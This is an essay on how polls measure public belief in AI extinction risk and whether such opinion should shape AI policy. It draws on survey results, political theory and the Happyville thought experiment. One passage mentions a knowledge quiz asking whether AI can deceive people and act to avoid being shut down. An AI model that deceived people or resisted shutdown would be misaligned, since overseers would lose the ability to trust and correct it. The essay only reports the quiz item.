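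The Existential Risk Observatory, a group interested in public awareness of AI risk, has asked Americans an open question of this sort four times, with samples of about 300 from Prolific. "Robots" and "computers" count as mentions of AI, but "technology" doesn't. The share who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With samples this small, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% could not easily be. The group calls its method rough and says that some respondents contradict themselves or don't take all the questions seriously.

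The table lists the results by the way of asking.

| Way of asking | Respondents | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage chance of extinction by 2100 | 912 college graduates, in Rodriguez and Harris | Median 2% |
| "1-in-X" chance by 2100, after ten examples | The same pool, in Rodriguez and Harris | Median 1 in 30 million |
| Percentage chance of extinction by 2100 | 2,407 US adults, in Jamie E and Moss | Most common answer about 1%, median 15%, mean 26% |
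| Likelihood in words | 2,444 US adults, in Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely within 10 years 9%, within 50 years 22% |
| Up to three causes from a list | British adults in 2023, in YouGov | 17% pick AI |
| Three causes in one's own words | 1,452 British adults in 2024, in Rethink Priorities | 9% name AI |
| Three causes in one's own words | About 300 US adults each time, in Existential Risk Observatory | From 7% in 2022 to 24% in the latest survey |

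### Opinions made up on the spot

Political scientists have long suspected that many people have no opinion on a subject until an interviewer asks for one. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse looked at Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, more should have switched over four years than over two, but no more did. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views on the question and everybody else was answering more or less at random.

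In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people don't have finished opinions. They have a range of considerations, many of which conflict, and they answer a pollster's question from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. A person asked about AI and extinction might have seen a film about killer robots, heard a scientist's warning on the radio, and watched a chatbot make a ridiculous mistake. Each is a real reason for an answer, but which of them she thinks of may depend on the previous question or on that morning's news.

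Some respondents to the extinction surveys appear to have made up their answers during the interview. The college graduates' median year for extinction was 2500, but their median forecast for the number of people yet to be born was only 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the world will reach that number in the early 2090s, about four centuries before their extinction date. Birth rates are likely to fall, but Williams cites a model in which women have only 1.2 children on average and at least 10 billion people are still born before 2200. At current birth rates, the graduates' extinction date implies about seven times as many births as they forecast, compared with three or four times as many for superforecasters and experts. The graduates may have pictured one way the world could end, guessed a date, and then guessed the number of births without checking it against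 the date.

The Existential Risk Observatory also asked its respondents for a probability of extinction, and found that many would give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk. Converse would probably have expected this. But the random answering he described doesn't explain why the share who name AI unprompted has more than tripled, since people who answer at random have no reason to mention AI more often each year. Zaller's account does explain the increase, because the more stories people hear about dangerous AI, the more likely one is to come to mind.

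If Zaller is right, a rising number reflects what people have been hearing more than a conclusion they have reached. His account also helps explain the effect of the odds format. Respondents who have just read about the chance of being struck by lightning, or of a newborn becoming president, judge extinction with rare events in mind.

### Believing in a danger and minding about it

People can think of a danger more readily without believing it has grown. In YouGov's British surveys, the share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by ten points between February 2022 and 2023, but the share expecting an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at between 9% and 11%. If people had added a new danger to the old ones, the second share should have risen too, unless they expected AI to take longer than a lifetime. They seem to have changed which dangers they would name more than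 how worried they were about extinction as a whole. When asked what they first think of when they hear about AI, 17% of Britons chose its apocalyptic potential, while 52% chose everyday matters such as its effect on jobs. Yet 64% wanted the government to draw up contingency plans for threats from AI and robots, 20 points more than a year earlier.

The poll that Jain describes, from the online magazine The Argument, separates belief from attention most clearly. In it, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. About 7% of that group put AI among their two most important issues, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These two percentages are estimated from rounded figures, so the true gap could be a little wider or could be zero. Either way, a campaigner who knows that a voter expects extinction has learned almost nothing about whether she will vote on AI.

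Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer for it in the 2022 elections. Similarly, voters in the AI poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but they did not oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that only a crisis will make AI matter to voters.

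The comparison with abortion may hold for jobs, but it is weak for extinction. Americans had argued about abortion for decades, and many had firm opinions that events could activate. Most of the 27% may have no such opinion about extinction. They may have called it likely when asked and then stopped thinking about it. If so, they have no firm belief to explain, which resolves Jain's puzzle of voters who expect human extinction but seem unconcerned.

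Answers about priorities also mix belief with attention. In the June 2023 survey, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities such as climate change were more important. Some of these people may still have thought the risk from AI quite serious. In addition, 68% of Americans worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, which means many of those who agreed with the statement must have worried little about AI day to day.

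### An evening at Harvard

If many lay people answer with whatever comes to mind, an hour of argument should be able to change their answers a good deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk on AI risk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, a co-author of the study and president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He spent 13 minutes summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

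Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This 20-point rise between midpoints makes the change look larger than it was, because the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

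These figures don't measure general public opinion, since people who attend a weekday evening talk with that title are unlikely to be typical. In a separate 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% on a similar question that did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. In the Harvard results, people less familiar with the topic tended to raise their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

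Zaller's account predicts roughly this pattern, because a new argument makes up a large part of what a newcomer knows about a subject and a small part of what an expert knows. But the pattern doesn't settle whether the newcomers learned something or were merely swayed by a good speaker. Kestin and Soares read the shift as genuine updating, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, but one would expect that equally if a bad argument had persuaded them. They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. The ratio compares the observed moves (29 up and 6 down) with a model in which moves up and down are equally probable, so it is strong evidence that the event raised people's estimates, but it doesn't show whether it should have.

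A more useful test here, from the section on lay evidence, is whether the newcomers would have moved just as far if AI were much safer than Soares thinks. If an equally skilled sceptic could have moved the same people 12 points in the other direction, their new estimates depend mostly on which talk they went to. Nobody has run that comparison, but there is some indirect evidence that the newcomers' shift was not learning. Before the event, how much people had heard about AI risk was unrelated to their estimates. If the newcomers were only catching up with better-informed people, they should have ended up at about the same level, but they ended up higher. A defender of the talk could say that people who have known an alarming argument for years may have grown numb to it, so the newcomers' reaction is the healthier one. That is possible, though it is odd to prefer the judgement of people who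 have only just heard about a subject.

There are other reasons for caution. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people whose views had just changed may have felt they had known very little. Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left unconvinced. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even when answering anonymously. The answer scale labelled 40–60% "roughly a coin flip", which is the natural choice for someone who has no idea. If some newcomers chose it for that reason and then moved up, they went from having no estimate to having one, and the size of their "shift" means little.

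People with settled views are harder to move. According to Karger, worried and sceptical participants in the adversarial collaboration spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood one another's arguments by the end, but still barely converged. In the longer tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, but Karger isn't sure whether the arguments or the news at the time caused this. So an estimate that an hour of talk can move by 12 points is much less settled than an expert's. A poll taken a month later could easily give a different answer, though being unsettled doesn't make the estimate less accurate.

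### What carries over between formats

Wording also affects experts' answers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different groups slightly different questions. Researchers who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Those who estimated the probability that humans' *inability to control* advanced AI would cause it gave a median of 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Researchers in the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Although occupations consist of tasks, they did not expect a 50% chance of automating every occupation until 2116.

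This weakens any argument that only the public's answers are artefacts of how the question was asked. The two groups' answers are still not equally unreliable, since doubling an estimate is a much smaller effect than multiplying it by 600,000. Experts who have already thought about the probability are probably less affected by the answer format, but nobody has yet asked them for odds, so anyone who quotes an expert median of a few per cent is assuming that the format made little difference.

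Comparisons between risks seem to change less with the answer format than the estimates themselves do. In percentages, the college graduates' median for extinction by AI was two-fifths of their median for extinction from any cause. In odds, it was half, even though both medians were several hundred thousand times lower. Two medians can't show whether individual people were consistent, but the result suggests that lay people have a rough view of how AI compares with other threats, even if they have no idea what number to put on the risk.

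The British surveys show a similar pattern. When people chose from YouGov's list, nuclear war came first, followed by climate change, pandemics, asteroids and AI. When Rethink Priorities let people answer in their own words, climate change came first and nuclear weapons second, but pandemics were still third and cosmic events fourth, with AI well behind. Either survey can therefore help an analyst compare public worry about AI with worry about pandemics, but neither shows how worried the public ought to be or how far apart people think the probabilities are.

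Polls can also track trends, provided pollsters keep the question the same. A list that doubles the share of people who mention AI presumably does so every year, so a rise from 5% to 17% on the same list is still a rise. The Existential Risk Observatory says that its open question and its question about probabilities usually showed similar trends. But a steady increase in mentions could mean that people take the danger more seriously, or that AI is in the news so much that it is the first thing they think of. British respondents' expectations of extinction in their lifetime have not changed, which suggests that attention accounts for a good part of the increase.

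Agreement on AI across political parties is harder to dismiss. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 12% of Democrats, 18% of independents and 18% of Republicans picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. For climate change the figures were 56%, 33% and 12%. If people simply repeated their party's position on extinction questions, AI should have divided them as climate change did. Random answers would also be similar across parties, but they would not explain why more people picked AI than zombies.

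Part of the agreement may come from the question's format. Respondents could pick only three causes, so Republicans, who rarely pick climate change, had more room for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests this is one reason voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely in Britain to mention AI. But the limit can't explain why, in September 2026, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain, because that question had no list.

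Zaller's account can explain the agreement between parties without assuming real knowledge or random answers. Party supporters draw on the same films and headlines until their leaders diverge, and then they follow them. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives on YouGov's question about concern would then be the start of such a split. But the parties would also agree if both had noticed the same real danger, so their agreement can't show which explanation is right. Asking the same people the same extinction question every few months would help. Converse found that national results can look stable while many individuals change sides, and equal shares of Democrats and Republicans could hide just as much switching.

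## Democratic grounds for giving public opinion a role

The instability of poll answers about extinction is a strong reason against using them as evidence, but a weaker objection to a legislator who treats them as democratic input, since voters may change their minds too. The legislator can argue that companies developing advanced AI impose a risk on everyone, and that people have a claim to a say over the risks others impose on them. On this argument, what people think should influence the decision, and polls show what they think.

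### The argument from imposed risk

Even the sceptics' estimates of the risk from AI are high enough to support the first premise, which seems to depend on expert opinion because a harmless technology imposes no risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, that would amount to 9.6 million expected deaths. Few people would let a company run a chemical plant with that many expected deaths without consulting the neighbours.

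Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion could still reject the premise. The claim to a say must lapse when a risk is small enough, because people impose tiny risks on each other all the time. A driver endangers every pedestrian she passes without asking them. For the same reason, a say can't be a veto. If every pedestrian could forbid the trip, nobody would drive, and if each of 8 billion people had a veto, nobody could build advanced AI or ban it.

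The second premise is a version of the all-affected principle in political theory, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute the principle's appeal to its simplicity. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies it to systems that help decide who gets a loan or a university place, and concludes that citizens must have the right to deliberate on how these systems use data, what objectives they pursue and how people can seek redress.

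Extinction looks like the easiest case for the principle because it would affect everybody. But slowing AI down would also affect people, such as a patient whose disease an AI system might help to cure. The principle therefore determines who should take part in the decision, but it is not an argument for caution.

The democratic argument concerns collective decisions, whereas a company's decision to train a new model is private. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern AI behaviour. Legislatures could take up the question, and a legislature that considers it and decides not to intervene has arguably made a collective decision too.

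### Beliefs, preferences and acceptable risk

Suppose a voter puts the probability of extinction from AI at 15%, wants a pause in development, and would tolerate a risk of at most 1% in return for large benefits. The argument from imposed risk gives her a claim because her life is at stake. This supports counting her 1%, which is her *acceptable-risk threshold*, the highest probability of a harm that a person or society is willing to tolerate. A legislator who ignores it is risking her life on terms she has refused. The argument doesn't support counting her 15%, because a legislator who thinks that figure is too high only disagrees with her about how AI systems will behave, and her right to a say over that behaviour doesn't make her estimate correct.

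Her wish for a pause is harder to classify, because it depends on both numbers. Suppose she would drop it if she learned that the risk was 0.1%. A legislator who believes the risk is 0.1% then has to choose between what she asks for and what she would ask for if she shared his belief. Economists illustrate a version of this problem with "Happyville", an imaginary town whose residents want to pay to remove a pollutant that every expert considers harmless.

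Few surveys ask about risk thresholds, but the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence did. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports the answers of 933 Australians. Of these, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, in which the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and added 20 years to people's lives, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

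These answers don't give a single threshold. If the other half of the sample would take the 1% gamble, at least 44% of respondents expect aviation-grade safety, a risk of 1 in 30 million, but would also accept a risk 300,000 times as high. These respondents aren't necessarily confused, because the gamble offered an enormous reward and the question about aviation apparently offered none. But nobody can tell how much risk people will tolerate without knowing what they get in return. Aviation is also a strange standard, since passengers choose to fly. A risk that companies impose on people who never use their products should, if anything, be lower.

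The answers about delay imply how people weigh waiting against risk. Someone who would wait ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk must think that a year without advanced AI is less bad than 0.45 points of risk. Majorities also supported a 50-year delay, and if that question offered the same reduction, they considered a year's wait less bad than 0.09 points. A government could use such figures, but as Noetel describes the question, it included what respondents would gain from the delay and not what they would lose, such as medical treatments that arrive a decade late.

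There is also no obvious way to get from individual thresholds to a collective one. If half the population refuses a 1% risk and the other half accepts it, a majority vote could go either way, and if the accepting side won, it would impose the risk on people who had refused it. Taking the lowest threshold gives the most cautious person a veto. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses the view that someone choosing for others should follow their attitude to risk if it is known and otherwise be cautious. He objects to using this view to require caution on behalf of future generations, partly because it is difficult to combine different people's interests and attitudes.

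Finally, applying a threshold requires an estimate of the risk. The college graduates' estimate in odds, 1 in 30 million, equals the risk of a single flight and so meets the aviation standard, but their estimate as a percentage, 2%, is 600,000 times too high. Noetel avoids this problem by taking the limit from the public and the probability from forecasters and experts, whose estimates of catastrophe are 2% or higher.

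### Citizens' aims and experts' means

Letting the public set the limit and experts estimate the probability fits a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Christiano. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argued that citizens should choose their society's aims, including the trade-offs among them, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests without noticing, so an arrangement has to treat people as equals in a way that they can see for themselves. An equal vote on the aims does this. An expert who chose everyone's aims would be putting her judgement above theirs. His argument does not depend on citizens choosing aims especially well.

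How much extinction risk to accept, and in exchange for what, is a choice of aims. The size of the risk is a question about means, as is whether a licensing system would cut it from 5% to 3%. Under Christiano's division, polls are therefore useful to a government for learning how much risk people will accept, but mostly not for learning how large the risk is.

The division of labor between citizens and experts works only if citizens can tell whether the experts are serving their aims. Christiano relies on people in between, such as politicians, journalists and rival experts, who understand enough of a specialist's work to detect mistakes or deception. This check is weak for AI, since many of the people best placed to assess AI companies' claims work for those companies.

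David Estlund reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows best is therefore entitled to rule. Experts may well be right, but he thinks power over other people needs a justification that no reasonable point of view rejects, and reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are. He also thinks fairness alone isn't enough, because a legislature that passed laws by tossing a coin would be fair, since nobody would have more influence than anyone else. He concludes that democratic procedures have authority because people can reasonably accept that they do better than chance.

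So being right about the risk would not have given a safety researcher the authority to ban AI, or given a chief executive whose system was in fact safe the authority to take the risk on everyone's behalf. Estlund's argument seems stronger here than in a field like bridge building, where nobody reasonably disputes who the engineers are. When informed estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of more than 160, it is reasonable to object to putting any one group in charge.

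But in Estlund's argument, authority belongs to the outcome of a procedure, just as a jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken. The argument doesn't imply that any single juror's opinion is more likely to be true, or that answers a pollster collects outside a decision-making procedure have authority.

### Ignorant voters and diverse groups

Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that inclusive decisions are also likely to be wiser. Her case for majority voting relies on results like Condorcet's jury theorem. Her case for deliberation draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individuals, who may think alike and get stuck in the same places. Since nobody knows in advance whose perspective a new problem will need, Landemore thinks it safest to include everyone.

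If Landemore is right, the democratic and epistemic grounds support the same practice. However, her argument requires people to recognise a better answer when somebody suggests it. In one of her examples, residents of New Haven work out how to make a dangerous bridge safe at night, and they can see whether a proposal makes sense. A group discussing whether extinction risk is 1% or 10% has no comparable check. It might do better on how workers will supervise AI systems, or which rules people would evade. Her argument is also about people who talk to one another, which poll respondents don't do. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she recommends assemblies of randomly chosen citizens.

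Jason Brennan argues the opposite in *Against Democracy* (2016). Voters know little about politics, which he thinks is understandable, because a single vote almost never changes the result and so they have little reason to learn. But he thinks citizens have a right to competent, good-faith decisions from those who hold power over them, much as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. On this view, a patient waiting for an AI-designed drug would have grounds to complain if an ignorant majority voted to stop the research.

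One of the remedies that Brennan discusses is to estimate what the public would want if it were informed. Researchers survey people's preferences, knowledge and background together, then calculate what a population with the same background and more knowledge would choose. A crude version is possible with Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The pollster scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can currently do. It also classed 64% of them as "not bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning that they wanted nobody ever to develop it, or nobody to do so before confirming that it was safe and controllable. The share was 72% among those with high scores and 49% among those with low scores. By this crude estimate, an informed public would be more cautious than the actual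 one, which is probably not what a critic of ignorant voters would expect.

The result depends on who counts as informed, though. The high scorers were more likely to be white, male and college-educated, and the published breakdown doesn't correct for this. The quiz also asked whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had read about the dangers of AI would have scored better. People who described their knowledge as advanced or expert had views closer to those of the low scorers. Of those who work on AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, although even they were more likely to support heavy regulation.

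Brennan's principle that incompetent bodies should not make high-stakes decisions would also condemn anyone who decided to impose a risk of extinction, including the well-educated people he would trust. No forecaster, company or ministry has a record of judging that risk, so none has shown competence at it.

### Who studies extinction

Christiano's proposal assumes that experts can work on the means without bringing in their own aims. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that researchers on human extinction have not done so. They say the field's most influential approach combines three unusual beliefs: that humans should explore life beyond their biological limits, that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, even by creating more people, and that effects on the distant future can matter most.

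These beliefs have shaped definitions of existential risk. Under one early and influential definition, failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would therefore be in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. A researcher who uses this definition and reports an existential risk of 10% has made a choice about which futures are worth having, and a reader who sees only the percentage won't notice.

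Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share this outlook. Even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative belief can still be true, but they worry that a small group, largely funded by very rich donors, has acquired influence over governments. They recommend that the field study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, and let a wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking. They want surveys of the public's moral intuitions, and preferably deliberation as well. These proposals give the public a say over values and acceptable risk, so they offer little support for averaging lay probabilities with expert ones.

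They also think that concentrating power is dangerous in itself. Fear of nuclear war gave a single person, the US president, the ability to launch a nuclear attack. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the disaster's severity.

One difficulty is that the public can overlook a danger for years. In 2016, only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction, so a research budget based on their answers would have set aside very little for the subject. Cremer and Kemp could reply that deliberation would have changed those answers, which may be true but is hard to check. *Existential risk and equal political liberty* (2024) raises a more general objection. John Rawls had argued that people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it would insist on democracy.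 The paper argues that such people would care greatly about existential risk, and since nobody knows which political system minimises it, they would have reason to prefer experimenting with different systems. This weakens the defence of democracy as a way to keep people safe, but has less force against the claim that people are entitled to a say over risks to their own lives, even if they would sometimes use it badly.

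### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply a principle similar to Estlund's requirement that power have a justification people can accept. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government restricting the open release of AI models would therefore have to explain to those who lose by it where its estimate of extinction risk came from, and that no government could do so.

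There is no past rate of extinction by AI on which to base an estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that there is no adequate theory either. Scientists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust from an asteroid impact would darken the sky, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. A government could therefore justify an estimate only by appealing to a forecaster's judgement, and defend that judgement by her record on other questions.

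A forecaster's track record wouldn't help to verify her estimate of a tiny probability, because errors about such probabilities barely affect Brier scores. Suppose two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which forecaster was better. They also want policymakers to ignore surveys that merely present researchers' aggregate numbers. Polls of the public usually fail this standard too, because pollsters seldom ask respondents for reasons.

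Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor vary in quality. The podcast Doom Debates, in the show notes to its episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accuses them of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning. But they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only to basing policy on these particular estimates. Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor already approve of forecasting AI milestones, so they and Hickman disagree mainly about whether skill at that carries over to predicting extinction.

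A reader who commented on the essay made what seems a better point, that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restricting AI development as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say such restrictions would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if it were high.

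The main disagreement is about who bears the burden of justification. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. On the argument from imposed risk, it falls on those who build the technology, because they endanger people who haven't agreed to it. Both positions apply much the same principle, that nobody should do things to people on grounds they can reasonably reject. But a reasonable person can reject either the claim that the risk is 10% or the claim that it is too small to matter, so the principle doesn't show whether to allow or forbid the technology while people disagree.

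A government could answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand by not relying on any one probability. It might tell the public that informed estimates run from about 0.1% to 20%, that half of those surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk, and that it will require safety testing until the range narrows. Citizens could examine and dispute that reasoning. Someone sure the true figure is 0.1% would not accept it, but she would know which step she rejects.

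### Consent and science as separate conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. Because both are required, an enthusiastic public can't make up for worried scientists, or the reverse, as could happen if their opinions were averaged.

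The conditions are separate, but much of the public's consent may depend on a scientific consensus. In Bryson Gillette's poll from the weeks before, 30% of adults wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI. About another 34% would allow it once somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. If all of that second group accepted a scientific consensus as confirmation, the share who might go along with development would rise from about a third to about two-thirds. The 30% are the reason to have a condition about consent, since no safety finding would satisfy them. Some of them may not want to live in a world where machines make the important decisions, and safety research can't show that they are mistaken.

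The statement doesn't specify how strong the buy-in must be, or whether establishing it would require a vote or only a poll. It also doesn't address whether a ban, which affects people too, needs buy-in of its own.

When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations at the top, with AI companies fourth. A legislator who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have a democratic reason to let experts make much of the decision. Estlund's objection doesn't apply to experts whom citizens have appointed and can dismiss, but it is less clear why a scientific organisation should determine whether people want superintelligence at all.

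Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults to divide future public debate on AI policy between science and the public's values. On average, respondents gave 57% to science and 42% to values. These figures are shares of the debate, so they don't show that 57% of Americans want more science. The average would also have been 57% if 14% of people had given everything to science and everyone else had split the debate equally. Given the share for values, respondents as a group did not want scientists to settle everything. The survey introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, and people might divide a debate about extinction differently.

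Science can't answer some of the survey's other questions. About 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, while 36% agreed that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it.

### Whether a poll can confer legitimacy

Even a poll that asks the right question may not produce a legitimate answer, because nobody authorised it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that publishing the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out principles for its models makes the document transparent without making the company accountable to the people it affects. Publishing a poll doesn't make the pollster accountable either. A client pays for the poll, the pollster words the questions, and nobody represents the other side. Before Bryson Gillette's respondents gave their views on superhuman AI, they read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level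 AI within months or even weeks. They also read that critics and supporters disagree, so the briefing wasn't one-sided, but in a legislature an opponent could have challenged the wording.

Polls have a democratic advantage over elections because they can isolate an issue. Only about 6% of the voters Jain describes put AI among their top two issues, so a politician who wins office can't claim that voters chose her AI policy. A good sample also includes people who seldom vote. Polls also make it harder for a company or a campaign to claim without evidence that it speaks for the public. For these purposes a poll doesn't need authority of its own, because it informs legislators who already have authority and whom voters can remove if they use that authority badly.

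The lack of deliberation is a more serious weakness. Just under two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported an immediate pause until developers had proven AI safe. A year later, after the September warnings, 48% in the Public First poll wanted a pause. The difference in wording is a more likely cause than a change in opinion, because the warnings are unlikely to have made people less cautious. Policy preferences therefore also depend on how the question is worded. One way to address this is a deliberative poll, in which a random sample discusses an issue before answering.

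Ballots count in full even though voters, like survey respondents, often don't deliberate much. But a voter knows that her ballot counts towards a decision, has usually heard the parties criticise each other, and takes part in a procedure whose result will bind her. A survey respondent who ticks "immediate pause" between two other questions has not agreed to be bound by the result.

National samples also leave out most of those at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and Australians about 0.3%. Fung and Gray describe people whose interests are profoundly affected by another country's decisions but who have no democratic way to influence them. If exposure to extinction risk gives Americans a claim to a say, it gives Nigerians the same claim. A 90% majority for superintelligence in the United States would show that the government had its own citizens' support, but not that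 anyone else had agreed to the risk. Surveys of adults also exclude children, who are the most likely of those now living to be alive in 2100.

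## Should policy follow the risk people perceive or the risk experts estimate?

A legislator who knows how much risk voters will accept still needs a probability to compare with that limit, and the voters' own estimate may be far from the experts'. *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) reduces this conflict to a simple case. The reader is director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults whose drinking water contains a natural contaminant. All the residents believe it may explain the town's above-average cancer rate, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The director has had it tested by the ten best risk assessors in the world, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. They found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses, and all ten would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The director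 has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust government officials and are still frightened.

Portney asks how much removing the contaminant is worth per year. Economists generally measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, which gives $1 million, but one could also answer zero or some figure in between. He then asks readers who chose $1 million whether they would make a factory pay that much in annual damages if it had put the contaminant in the water and been sued.

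The lawsuit is harder to support. Residents who buy a useless filter spend their own money, but the factory would be paying for a harm it hadn't caused. A pause in AI development is more like the lawsuit, because much of the burden would fall on companies, and on patients who wait longer for a drug. A respondent can tell a pollster that she wants a pause without giving anything up.

### What the filter is worth

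The case for respecting the residents' willingness to pay is that officials shouldn't replace people's judgement with their own. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* reports a version of this argument from Dudley and Mannix, who oppose regulating consumers for their own good. They want economic analysis to record what consumers think, and they point out that governments may not change election results on the theory that voters are irrational. But an election decides who governs and doesn't establish facts about the water. The residents want the filter because they want fewer cancers, and it won't prevent any, so the amount they would pay doesn't measure what they would gain, just as a customer who pays $1,000 for a glass ring, thinking it is a diamond, hasn't received $1,000 worth of jewellery.

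Another answer is to correct the residents' beliefs. Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, argues that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this is sometimes paternalistic. He treats information as something a government can buy and works out how much to provide. A campaign costing $50 per resident that convinced most of the town would be a better purchase than a $600 filter. Portney rules this out by assuming that attempts to explain the risk to residents have already failed.

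A third possibility is to count the fear itself as a harm. In Johansson-Stenman's *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (2008), people's well-being depends on both the objective risk and the perceived one, partly because being afraid is unpleasant. Suppose $300 of each resident's $1,000 is for peace of mind and the rest is for the cancers she expects to avoid. Removal is then worth $300,000 a year to the town in peace of mind, if the residents trust the officials who install the filter enough to stop worrying. The director can count this benefit even if he doesn't think the water is dangerous.

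For AI extinction, the harm done by fear itself is probably small compared with the alarm in the polls, since most Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities worried little about AI from day to day. Halting a technology would be a disproportionate way to relieve so little anxiety. A government that cared only about fear could reduce it by suppressing the warnings, so fear can't be the only thing that matters.

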